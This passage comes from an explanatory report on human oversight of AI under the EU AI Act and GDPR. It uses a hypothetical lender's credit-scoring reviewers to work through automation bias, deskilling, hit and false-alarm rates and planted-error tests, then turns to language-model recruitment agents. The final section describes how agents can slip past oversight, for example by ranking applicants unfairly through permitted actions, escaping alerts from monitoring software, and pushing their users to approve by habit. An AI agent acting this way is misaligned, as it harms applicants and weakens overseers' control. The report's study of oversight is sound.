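| Knowledge | Understands broadly how the algorithm reaches its results | Training, under the ICO's draft | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Information | All relevant data, including facts the algorithm lacks | The extent of profiling counts in the assessment | The output and any other relevant information |
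| Power | May overrule the output, and does so when necessary | Real influence on the decision | Authority to make or change the decision |
| Time | Enough for the decision, with no fixed figure | No figure in the statute | Not part of the definition |
| If the person's part is not real | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Generally allowed with safeguards | Notice, access to information, and a right to opt out or appeal |

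All of the tests require a person who understands the output, considers more than the output and can change the result. They differ most on time and on whether the person actually uses that power. Under California's wording, a reviewer with 3.75 minutes per file could qualify if the lender showed that they reviewed the relevant information in that time. The Dutch regulator would ask about the workload directly. None of the tests requires reviewers to be right, so a lender can pass one and still refuse many creditworthy people.

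In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, separately from the Omnibus that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to PPC Land, the proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions for permitted processing. An organisation could then decide by automated means alone even if a person could have made the decision.

### Why meeting Article 22 may not satisfy Article 14

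Article 22 of the GDPR concerns individual decisions about a person, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns a system's risks throughout its use. Article 22 also applies to simple software that would not count as AI, if the effect on the person is serious enough. Article 14 covers only AI, but it has no exception for consent or contracts.

Suppose the lender hires two full-time reviewers who examine every recommended refusal well. It has a strong argument that its refusals comply with Article 22. But it isn't overseeing the system as a whole, because nobody watches the 48,000 approvals or has the authority to stop the system. If a failed bureau connection makes approvals jump, the reviewers will notice only that they have fewer refusals to examine.

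Suppose the lender sends all refusals automatically and employs a well-trained risk manager who checks approval rates every day, investigates anomalies and can halt the system. That may be reasonable oversight if the software company has identified it as a suitable measure, but each refusal is still an automated decision. The lender would need one of the exceptions in Article 22, which might be hard to justify, and would have to offer applicants human intervention afterwards.

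The same difference applies to setting the 25% cut-off. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement, because someone limits in advance what a system may do and can revise the limit later. It can be a useful part of oversight, as with the insulin pump's dose limit. But the person who chose 25% in January has not considered the woman who applies in June, so setting the cut-off would not count as human involvement in her refusal.

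The lender can assign both tasks to the same people if it pays for the time both take. Rereading 200 past decisions a month at 15 minutes each takes another 600 hours a year. With the 3,000 hours of refusal reviews, the total is 3,600 hours, or about 2.4 full-time posts. Someone other than the original reviewer should do the rereading, since people are poor at finding their own mistakes.

### Losing the skill to disagree

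Reviewers who can assess a loan without the score may become less able to do so after a few years of using it. The best-known recent evidence for such a loss of skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software highlights possible adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, while the doctor examines the patient with a camera.

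After the AI's introduction, doctors used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and sex.

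This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients in the second period, fewer than they had found without it in the first. Randomised trials generally show that such software increases detection, so the patients or the working conditions may have changed too. The study covered only the three months after AI was introduced and 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 previous colonoscopies, so it can't show whether a loss would last or what would happen to beginners.

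Research on pilots gives a more precise idea of which skills fade. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. After years of automated flying, the pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose thoughts wandered during automated flight tended to do worse. The sample was small, but the result is relevant to the lender because its reviewers do almost entirely mental work.

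Skill loss in office work may go unnoticed for years. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes an accounting firm that stopped using software for managing fixed assets and discovered that its staff could no longer do the work properly. We can't tell from one firm how common this is, but a deployer may overestimate its staff in the same way, because people who work with reliable software rarely have to show that they could manage without it.

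The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests two measures. Reviewers can regularly receive cases without any algorithmic output, or they can record their own judgement before they see the output, a method called cognitive forcing. The lender could hide the score in every tenth file until the reviewer has decided. That would be 1,200 files a year, or two or three a day for each reviewer, at little extra cost because the other steps stay the same. The applicants in those files would still get a full review.

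Recruitment raises a harder problem, because a reviewer hired straight into checking scores may never acquire the skills that experienced credit officers can lose. Faas and colleagues also warn that moving from doing a task to supervising it can make work monotonous and detach people from their expertise. The lender could have new staff assess ordinary loan applications by hand for several months, and give all reviewers some of that work every week. This would also help staff keep the skills they need on days without the system, when the lender's plan assumes that they can assess 60 applications by hand.

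## Measuring whether the oversight works

Even if the example lender hires enough reviewers, trains them and gives them time, it may still not know whether they change the right decisions. To find out, it needs to measure the hit rate, H, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers overturn, and the false-alarm rate, F, which is the share of correct outputs that they overturn. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how well people tell a real signal from noise.

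Reviewers need a definition of "wrong" that they can act on. Here a recommended refusal is wrong if the lender's credit rules, applied to correct and complete facts, would have led to approval. It is not wrong merely because the applicant would have repaid, since many people with a 38% chance of default do repay and no reviewer can tell in advance which ones will.

### When reviewers add more errors than they remove

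Call p the share of outputs that are wrong. As shares of all outputs, reviewers remove p × H errors and add (1 − p) × F new ones, so oversight lowers the number of errors only if:

p × H > (1 − p) × F

Suppose that a tenth of the lender's 12,000 recommended refusals are wrong and that reviewers overturn 60% of those.

| | No reviewers | H = 60%, F = 5% | H = 60%, F = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals that remain | 1,200 | 480 | 480 |
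| Right refusals overturned | 0 | 540 | 1,080 |
| Total errors | 1,200 | 1,020 | 1,560 |

The reviewers in the last column catch just as many wrong refusals, but the lender would make fewer errors without them. The break-even false-alarm rate is only about 6.7% because there are nine right refusals for every wrong one, so overturning even a small share of the right ones produces many errors.

The limit gets tighter as the system improves. If better data cut p to 5% and the reviewers stayed as good as in the middle column, the lender would have 600 errors without reviewers and 810 with them. The lender therefore has to repeat the measurement after every significant update to the system, even if its staff haven't changed.

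### When one kind of error is worse

Counting errors treats a mistaken refusal and a mistaken approval as equally bad. If a mistaken refusal does w times as much harm as a mistaken approval, the condition becomes:

w × p × H > (1 − p) × F

With F at 10%, reviewers correct 720 refusals and wrongly approve 1,080 people. They do more good than harm if w is above 1.5, so someone who thinks a mistaken refusal is twice as bad as a mistaken approval would keep the reviewers.

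The lender's accountants may reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose a mistaken refusal costs the lender €300 in lost profit and a mistaken approval costs it €900 on average. Even with F at 5%, the reviewers save the lender €216,000 but lose it €486,000. Article 14 of the AI Act is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the lender can't use its own losses as the weight. It should still count the harm to borrowers who end up with debts they can't repay. It should also set w before it sees any results, so that it can't pick a value that justifies what it already does.

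### What the override rate leaves out

Many organisations track only how often reviewers override the system. That figure mixes three unknowns:

override rate = p × H + (1 − p) × F

An override rate of 1%, or 120 of the lender's 12,000 cases, could mean any of the following.

| Wrong refusals the system recommends | What reviewers overturn | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | All 120 wrong refusals | 0 |
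| 1,200 | 120 of the wrong refusals | 1,080 |
| 1,200 | 120 right refusals | 1,320 |

A low rate is therefore compatible with excellent oversight. Baum and Laux make a similar point about overseers who act as a switch. Someone who watches attentively and doesn't intervene has no effect on the output, but would have prevented a defective one.

A high override rate is equally poor evidence that the oversight works. Reviewers with H at 60% and F at 5% override 10.5% of the recommendations and leave 1,020 errors. Reviewers who overrode 10.5% at random would leave 2,208.

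### Planting errors

To measure H directly, the lender can plant errors and count how many its reviewers catch. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode for this, which deployers can also use for training. In one of AESIA's examples, the planted error is a welfare payment that doesn't fit a family's income and needs.

Small tests give imprecise estimates. If the lender plants 50 errors and reviewers catch 30, the measured hit rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. With F at 5%, reviewers need a hit rate above 45% to reduce errors, so this result is barely enough to show that they help. If they caught 120 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

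An average can also hide large differences between people. If two reviewers caught 30 of 50 errors, one could have caught 22 of 25 and the other 8 of 25. The lender would then need to retrain or reassign the second reviewer, and a new interface for everyone would be a poor use of money.

The test also needs correct recommendations. Without them the lender cannot estimate F, and reviewers who know that half the files contain a planted error will look much harder than they do on an ordinary day. To match the real share of errors, the lender could hide 50 errors among 500 files. At 15 minutes per file, that takes 125 hours, or €5,000 at €40 an hour. If reviewers overturned 22 of the 450 correct recommendations, F would lie between about 3% and 7%, a range that still includes the break-even point.

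Reviewers can also overturn a planted error for the wrong reason, for example because they distrust the system in general. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models do the overseeing, counts a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer names the rule that the recommendation broke. The lender can apply the same test to the one-line reasons its reviewers record. A reviewer who writes "missed payments belong to another person" has scored a right-reason hit, while one who writes "seems harsh" probably got lucky.

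#### Separating automation bias from difficult files

The 20 missed errors may have been hard to find, so a hit rate of 60% does not show automation bias. To isolate it, the lender has to compare reviewers who see the recommendation with reviewers who judge the same files without it. If reviewers without the recommendation reach the right decision in 40 of 50 cases and reviewers who see it do so in 30, the gap is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 17 or 18 points. The recommendation has probably misled some reviewers, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

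The draft oversight standard's clause on testing for automation bias is short. In the contents list DIN published, it shares a page with the clause on awareness and the start of the next topic, so it is unlikely to prescribe sample sizes or a detailed procedure.

#### Using real decisions

The lender can get a more precise estimate from the 200 decisions it rereads each month. If it draws them at random from the recommended refusals, it checks 2,400 a year. About 240 of those refusals would be wrong, enough to estimate H to within about 6 points, and about 2,160 would be right, enough to estimate F to within about 1 point. But the person who rereads a file may miss the same things the original reviewer missed. If neither of them checks whose missed payments the bureau has listed, both will call the refusal right. Planted errors avoid this problem because the tester already knows the answer.

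The lender can also test how much the score sways reviewers in cases where nobody knows the right answer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in college admissions that measured only whether different scores led to different decisions about the same person. The lender could give some reviewers a file marked 24% and others the same file marked 26%. Two equally good versions of the formula might easily differ by that much, so if reviewers approve the applicant at 24% and refuse at 26%, their decision depends on an arbitrary difference in the calculation.

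#### Checklists and tests

An authority could instead check oversight against a list of items such as "there is a stop button" or "the overseer has received training". Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that such a checklist can assume oversight is effective without showing that it is. They also point out that empirical tests need specialist staff, that the results may not carry over to other settings, and that it is unclear how often to repeat the tests. They suggest using a checklist first and adding a test where the result is unclear.

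The cost objection is weak for an organisation that makes thousands of similar decisions, as the lender's €5,000 test shows. It is stronger for a small clinic whose system rarely fails, because staff there might take years to see 50 realistic errors.

### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports one of the largest experiments on professionals who check AI advice, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The experiment began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, called "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. The researchers then trained "generic" AI systems, which used gender and nationality, and "fair" ones, which did not, to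 predict the results.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. They earned more if the applicants they chose did well. A third had no AI, a third had a fair AI and a third had a generic AI. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, which discriminated strongly in favour of men. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the advantage for women disappeared. With the generic AI, women and Italians were at a disadvantage.

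Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. They rejected a lot of advice, good and bad about equally, so H and F in the arithmetic above were both high. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. They also conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, which goes slightly beyond their data, since personal preferences influenced choices just as much without any AI.

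Only a few euros were at stake, and choosing between two strangers differs from checking a loan file. But the experiment reveals a problem that better incentives would not remove. Each choice of a man over a woman may look reasonable, even when the totals show a preference for men. A reviewer who sees one file at a time will have difficulty noticing that preference, so the lender also needs the bias tests on groups.

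The 13 professionals who were interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer, asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had been correct. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. A planted-error test would give the lender this data.

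### Do people and AI do better together?

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve on the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. Most of the experiments used AI systems that are now several generations old. If the pattern holds, combinations will do worse than the AI alone on more tasks as AI overtakes people.

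But the comparison in that study is stricter than the one Article 14 implies. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition for oversight: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and "synergy", where people and AI together outperform either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues tested for synergy. A lender's reviewers need to reduce the harm that its credit-scoring system would do without them, and they could achieve this even if the lender's best credit officers would do better without the system.

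Newer work suggests that results depend heavily on which errors remain. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that untrained reviewers caught about 80% of a face recognition algorithm's false matches at its strictest setting. But their sensitivity, a measure that combines hits and false alarms, was only moderate. By the standard formula, such reviewers would also reject roughly four in ten correct matches. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches but made the remaining ones harder for people to spot, so H may not stay constant when a system improves.

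Courts provide evidence from real decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes an experiment with the Public Safety Assessment, an American tool that estimates the risks of releasing a defendant before trial. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their rates of both types of error in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see them. The review also cites a 2025 finding that some judges outperform the algorithm's recommendations. They appear to make good use of information that the algorithm lacks, while weaker judges do not, so an average for all judges would describe neither group well.

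Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to their performance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote software. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular problem. A lender would learn little about H by asking its reviewers how well they were doing.

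### Breast screening in Sweden

The best results come from a trial that gave people and AI different tasks. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist still read every examination scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial in which researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard mammogram reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one.

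| | With AI | Standard reading by two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would count as no worse if it increased interval cancers by less than 20%. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.18, which met that standard. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as "fewer missed cancer cases", but chance could explain the fall in interval cancers from 93 to 82. The higher sensitivity is firmer evidence, although sensitivity did not improve for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

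The trial also shows how much data it takes to measure rare errors. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Researchers could be confident of the increase only later in the trial.

MASAI measured the whole arrangement, not how well radiologists correct the AI. It had no AI-only group, so nobody can calculate H and F from it. The single reader probably still mattered. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a separate study of past mammograms, reports that the software version used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. In MASAI's arrangement, only one radiologist would have read the other 12.9%. A newer version raised the share given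 the highest score to 93.5%, so an update can change how much depends on the single reader.

A lender could copy the idea by giving most files to one reviewer and the doubtful ones to two. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement matters most in ambiguous cases. But a credit score doesn't identify files that contain a mistake, the way a mammography score identifies images where a radiologist may find cancer. The lender would need a separate alert to pick the doubtful files, such as the one for names that match two bureau files.

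### Does awareness of automation bias change anything?

Under Article 14(4)(b), overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and note that the Act names no other. They expect many providers to treat it as a duty to put a notice in the manual, but argue that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so providers have to check whether their measures work.

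Psychologists generally treat overreliance as something people do. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) quotes a definition of it as "the actual action conducted", rather than a feeling or an attitude. On that definition, awareness reduces overreliance only if it changes people's decisions.

There is little direct evidence on whether awareness helps, and what exists is discouraging. The professionals in the Commission's experiment knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but it still influenced them. This is only a partial test, because they were warned about the AI's bias and not their own. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

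The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which cognitive forcing, where people decide before seeing the AI's answer, reduced overreliance. Explanations can increase overreliance, but they help when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone.

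Automation bias may be weaker among professionals than many studies suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. All four had tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine had paid online workers to judge matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Thirteen studies are too few to settle the question, and radiologists have shown the bias in their own work. It is also unclear what makes the bias worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, reports that even the effect of time pressure varies between tasks.

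Laux and Ruschemeier point out that warnings may also lead people to reject good advice, and that the Act seems to treat this as the lesser problem. If training raised the lender's H from 60% to 65% and F from 5% to 8%, reviewers would miss 420 wrong refusals and overturn 864 right ones. That makes 1,284 errors, compared with 1,020 before the training and 1,200 with no reviewers. The training would still look like a success if it were judged only by how many planted errors reviewers caught.

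The lender should therefore compare H and F before and after any training, ideally with some reviewers trained later for comparison. If the figures don't improve, it can change the procedure so that reviewers record their own decision first. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers probably have a duty to address the bias too, because they control causes such as workload. A breach would be difficult to prove, since one bad decision rarely shows bias and courts would probably rely on experts, who could look for decisions logged seconds apart, for example.

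### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, rejects the idea that requiring human oversight protects people. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that most research shows people cannot reliably correct algorithms' errors and biases. It also argues that the rules cause harm by creating a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt flawed systems, and by shifting blame away from the companies that sell the systems and the officials who choose them.

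Green proposes replacing reliance on individual overseers with institutional review. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then examine this justification, and a democratic body would have to approve it before the agency could use the system.

Supporters of oversight can point to cases where it works. The Parliament Magazine article mentions child welfare staff who corrected wrong advice, and the Swedish radiologists did well with AI support. Supporters can also note that much of the earlier evidence came from people with no training or stake in the task. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* acknowledges that oversight often fails and sets out what overseers need to succeed. Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as one layer of a larger safety system, since it cannot address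 every risk.

These replies are a stronger answer to Green's claim about what people can do than to the one about accountability. Even the lender's better reviewers, with H at 60% and F at 5%, would catch 720 wrong refusals each year but let 480 through. If the lender blamed the reviewers who signed those 480 letters, the software company would have little reason to fix the formula.

Institutional review is also difficult because it needs something to compare the algorithm with. When Amsterdam stopped its welfare model, applicants went back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. A review of the algorithm alone would have missed the caseworkers' bias. The proposal also suits a city better than a private lender, which has no council to approve its software.

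Green's demand for evidence is easier to transfer, and several defenders of oversight share it. The Parliament Magazine article calls for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest such tests could become the "gold standard" for dealing with automation bias, though they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would impose the cost on every high-risk system. For now, no authority has to approve the lender's oversight or see a measured hit rate before the lender starts using the system.

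## Applying the duties to general-purpose models and AI agents

The software company behind the credit score can list every loan it used for training, but a firm that builds on a language model usually can't list the training data, because another company trained the model on a vast amount of text and often keeps that text secret. The AI Act calls such a model a general-purpose AI model if it displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

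Suppose the example lender also receives 4,000 job applications a year and wants a language model to read each CV, score it against the job description and rank the applicants. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* divides this work into five stages: extracting facts from CVs, converting them into a form that software can compare, scoring, shortlisting, and a final decision by a recruiter. One prompt can cover everything up to the scoring. The researchers worked with the compliance and software teams of Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, so their case resembles the lender's.

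### When the lender becomes a provider

If the lender buys a finished recruitment product, the vendor is the provider and the lender is the deployer, as with the credit score. But if one of its recruiters pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a ranking, the lender becomes the provider under Article 25, just as it would if it used a marketing tool to refuse loans. Data Protection Report says that building an agent to sift CVs has the same effect. It advises firms to adopt policies and, ideally, technical controls to avoid becoming providers by accident.

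Not every hiring tool is high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines exempt software that extracts facts from CVs or schedules interviews under Article 6(3). A tool that writes a job advertisement from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications may also be exempt, but not if it works out the necessary qualifications itself. The lender's ranking system is high-risk because it evaluates candidates.

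*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law treats a model and the system built on it separately. The model company has the duties for general-purpose models. The lender has the duties for the high-risk system, including proving conformity, although it can't inspect the model, which is the system's most important component.

### What the model company has to disclose

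Article 53 requires the model company to describe its model to three audiences, in different detail.

| Document | Who can see it | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, and national authorities | Detailed specification of the model, its training methods and the reasons for key design choices |
| Information for firms that build on the model (Annex XII) | Those firms, including the lender | High-level description of the model, its development and the origin of its data |
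| Public summary | Everyone | Types of training data, set out in a Commission template |

The lender might learn from these that the training text came mostly from web pages, books and computer code, but probably not how many CVs were among the web pages, or in which languages. The voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds a Model Documentation Form with details such as intended purpose and known limitations. But the recruitment paper finds that the form largely follows the two annexes, so most of the gap remains. Model companies can also withhold trade secrets.

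The lender can ask for more under two articles. Article 53 also contains a general duty to give firms the information they need to meet their own obligations, and *Regulating AI Agents* argues that this duty could extend to a model's known biases. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on information, technical access and other help. The AI Office may recommend standard terms for these agreements, but it had published none when the recruitment paper appeared.

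A lender with 4,000 applications a year has little bargaining power against a large model company. It should at least ask which languages the company tested, whether performance differs between groups of people, how much notice it gives before changing the model, and whether it considers the model suitable for hiring. It should ask before it builds anything, because a company that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses doesn't have to give the help that Article 25 otherwise requires.

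### Does Article 10 reach data the lender never saw?

Article 10 applies to training data, but the Act leaves room for disagreement about what that term covers. *Regulating AI Agents* describes a narrow reading, which includes only the data that the system's provider uses to adapt the model, and a broad reading, which also includes the data that the model company used to train it.

The narrow reading fits the Act's separation of models from systems and the rule that a provider who trains no model has to apply Article 10 only to its testing data. The recruitment paper applies that rule because its pipeline uses a language model without further training.

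*Regulating AI Agents* concludes that the duty to record where personal data came from, and why it was originally collected, can be read broadly to include the model's training data. The argument starts with the European Data Protection Board, which has said that organisations using a model that retains personal data may have to assess whether its developer trained it lawfully, including where the data came from. The AI Act requires deployers to use the provider's information when they assess the impact on data protection. The provider therefore needs to know where the model's data came from, and only the model company can tell it.

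That argument supports a duty to pass on facts about origin, but it doesn't show that the lender must prove the training text is "sufficiently representative" of job applicants, which no outsider could do. Applying Article 10 in full to the model's data would make it nearly impossible for firms to use a closed model for hiring, but exempting that data would leave what may be the largest source of bias in the system outside the Act's main article on data. Until an authority or court settles the question, the lender should ask the model company in writing for the origin and original purpose of any personal data, and keep the answer even if it is a refusal.

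### What the lender still controls

Under either reading, Article 10 covers the data the lender uses to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further. Past hiring decisions are the obvious choice, but a risky one. *Regulating AI Agents* describes how Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool after finding that it had learned from earlier hiring to mark down CVs that mentioned women's activities. A lender that does no fine-tuning keeps its own past preferences out of the system but still inherits whatever the model learned elsewhere. The recruitment paper recommends that such a firm record whether it considered a system it could train itself, and why it decided against one.

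The lender also chooses the documents that its software retrieves and adds to the model's input, such as the job description or a profile of successful employees. If the profile describes five people who all attended the same university, the model may favor applicants from that university. Someone should check who wrote each document and when, and whether every criterion in it relates to the job.

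The lender should treat prompts, the written instructions to the model, as carefully as a formula's settings, keeping each version and repeating its tests when the wording changes. It can also remove one item at a time from the CVs, such as an employment gap or the name of a school, and check how the scores change.

The test set gives the lender the most control because it shows what the system does to applicants, whatever the model learned in training. The lender can take 400 real CVs that mention a women's sports club, make copies that say only "sports club", and score both versions. If 30 people reach the shortlist threshold only with the altered CV and 12 only with the original, the gap of 18 is probably real, because the two numbers would rarely differ by more than about 13 if the wording had no effect. A language model may also score the same CV differently on two occasions, so the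 lender should first score the unchanged CVs twice to find out how many results change by chance.

The recruitment paper's toolkit contains 488 questions on Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV. Many concern the test set, such as whether the system treats similar qualifications from different countries as equivalent, whether people with different perspectives labelled the examples, and whether the system can cope with applicants who used AI to write their CVs. These are good questions, but the researchers have yet to study whether answering them improves systems in real hiring departments. A team with 488 questions to answer may also fill in forms instead of running tests.

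A public test set is a poor choice because the model may have been trained on it, and would then do better on it than on new applicants. The lender can avoid this by using recent CVs from its own files, if it has a legal ground to reuse them. The lender should rerun the whole set whenever the model company updates the model.

### Why a published summary doesn't let outsiders check the data

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three fallacies in rules that make AI companies disclose information about their data. Lawmakers assume that the required disclosures are enough to meet their goals, that companies will disclose accurately, and that publication will change how companies behave.

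The first assumption matters most for Article 10. An outsider can learn from documentation which steps a company says it took to improve its data, but Shen and colleagues argue that checking whether the data is representative requires the full dataset or a sufficiently large random sample. The sample has to be random because a company that picks the examples itself can leave out unfavorable ones.

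The sample size needed depends on what the auditor wants to know. A random sample of 10,000 documents would show the share of German text to within about one percentage point. But if one document in 100,000 is a CV from someone with a vocational qualification, the sample would most likely contain none, so the auditor would learn nothing about how the data portrays such people.

A more limited form of access lets someone ask whether a particular document is in the dataset. This would help an applicant who wants to know whether a company trained its model on her CV, but Shen and colleagues found no policy that requires such access. Checking the answers also requires access to the data. Questioning the model isn't enough, because a model can retain a text without reproducing it, and can produce passages word for word that were not in its training data.

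The comparison for the second assumption is American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped checking labels this way. The agency had expert scientists and products it could test in a laboratory, while few AI regulators have either the staff or an equivalent test. The EU is better placed than California, whose disclosure law names no agency to enforce it. The Commission has a standard template and, since August 2026, the power to fine model companies, but fining a company for publishing nothing doesn't ensure that published summaries are accurate.

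Even an accurate summary may change little. A company can list thousands of sources without showing which ones matter, or describe them only as "publicly available online content". And if all the good models were trained on much the same web pages, the lender can't use the summaries to choose a better one.

Shen and colleagues also point out that representative training data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, since developers can correct for gaps during training. So although wider access would help an authority check the data, the lender would still have to test its own system.

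### Why Article 14 is hard to apply to agents

An AI agent is a system that plans a series of steps and carries them out through other software with little human involvement. The Act doesn't use the term, but Nannini and colleagues conclude that agents meet every element of its definition of an AI system. The recruitment agents they describe rank candidates, book interviews through a calendar, draft rejection emails and hold first conversations by chat.

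A credit score gives the reviewer one figure to judge, and an agent gives a chain of actions. This makes each of the abilities in Article 14(4) harder to provide:

- **Understanding and monitoring.** An agent can act faster than anyone can read and may pass work to other agents. People also have a limited understanding of how it reaches its decisions.
- **Remaining aware of automation bias.** Someone who gets dozens of requests for approval a day can easily fall into the habit of agreeing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that agents ask their own users for approval. The recruiter who wants the shortlist by noon is then also the overseer.
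- **Interpreting the output.** A wrong rejection may come from a diploma that the agent misread eight steps earlier.
- **Overriding and reversing.** Nobody can unsend an email.
- **Stopping.** An automatic shutdown works only if someone has specified in advance what should trigger it. Returning to an earlier state works only if the agent has done nothing irreversible since.

*Regulating AI Agents* calls it naive to assume that people can follow an agent in real time and stop or undo what it does. This is fair for an agent with broad internet access, but too pessimistic for the lender's agent. The lender decides which software its agent can use, and can hold every email for a day so that a recruiter can still cancel it. Someone who can stop the agent also doesn't need to predict a problem, but they do need to notice it.

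Nannini and colleagues recommend starting with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act. If the lender's agent stores which candidates recruiters liked and adjusts its rankings, the lender must be able to trace those adjustments or switch the memory off.

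### Four ways to supervise an agent, and what they cost

Assume that the lender's agent takes 12 actions for each of the 4,000 applications, or 48,000 a year.

| Arrangement | Staff time per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter approves every action | 800 hours (one minute each) | Recruiters see isolated steps and get used to approving them |
| The agent only reads and drafts, and a recruiter approves each decision letter | 667 hours (ten minutes each) | The agent can rank people unfairly using only permitted actions |
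| Monitoring software raises alerts | 86 hours (516 alerts, ten minutes each) | It misses some harmful actions, and most alerts are false |
| A recruiter reviews 400 applications afterwards | 100 hours (15 minutes each) | An applicant may already have taken another job |

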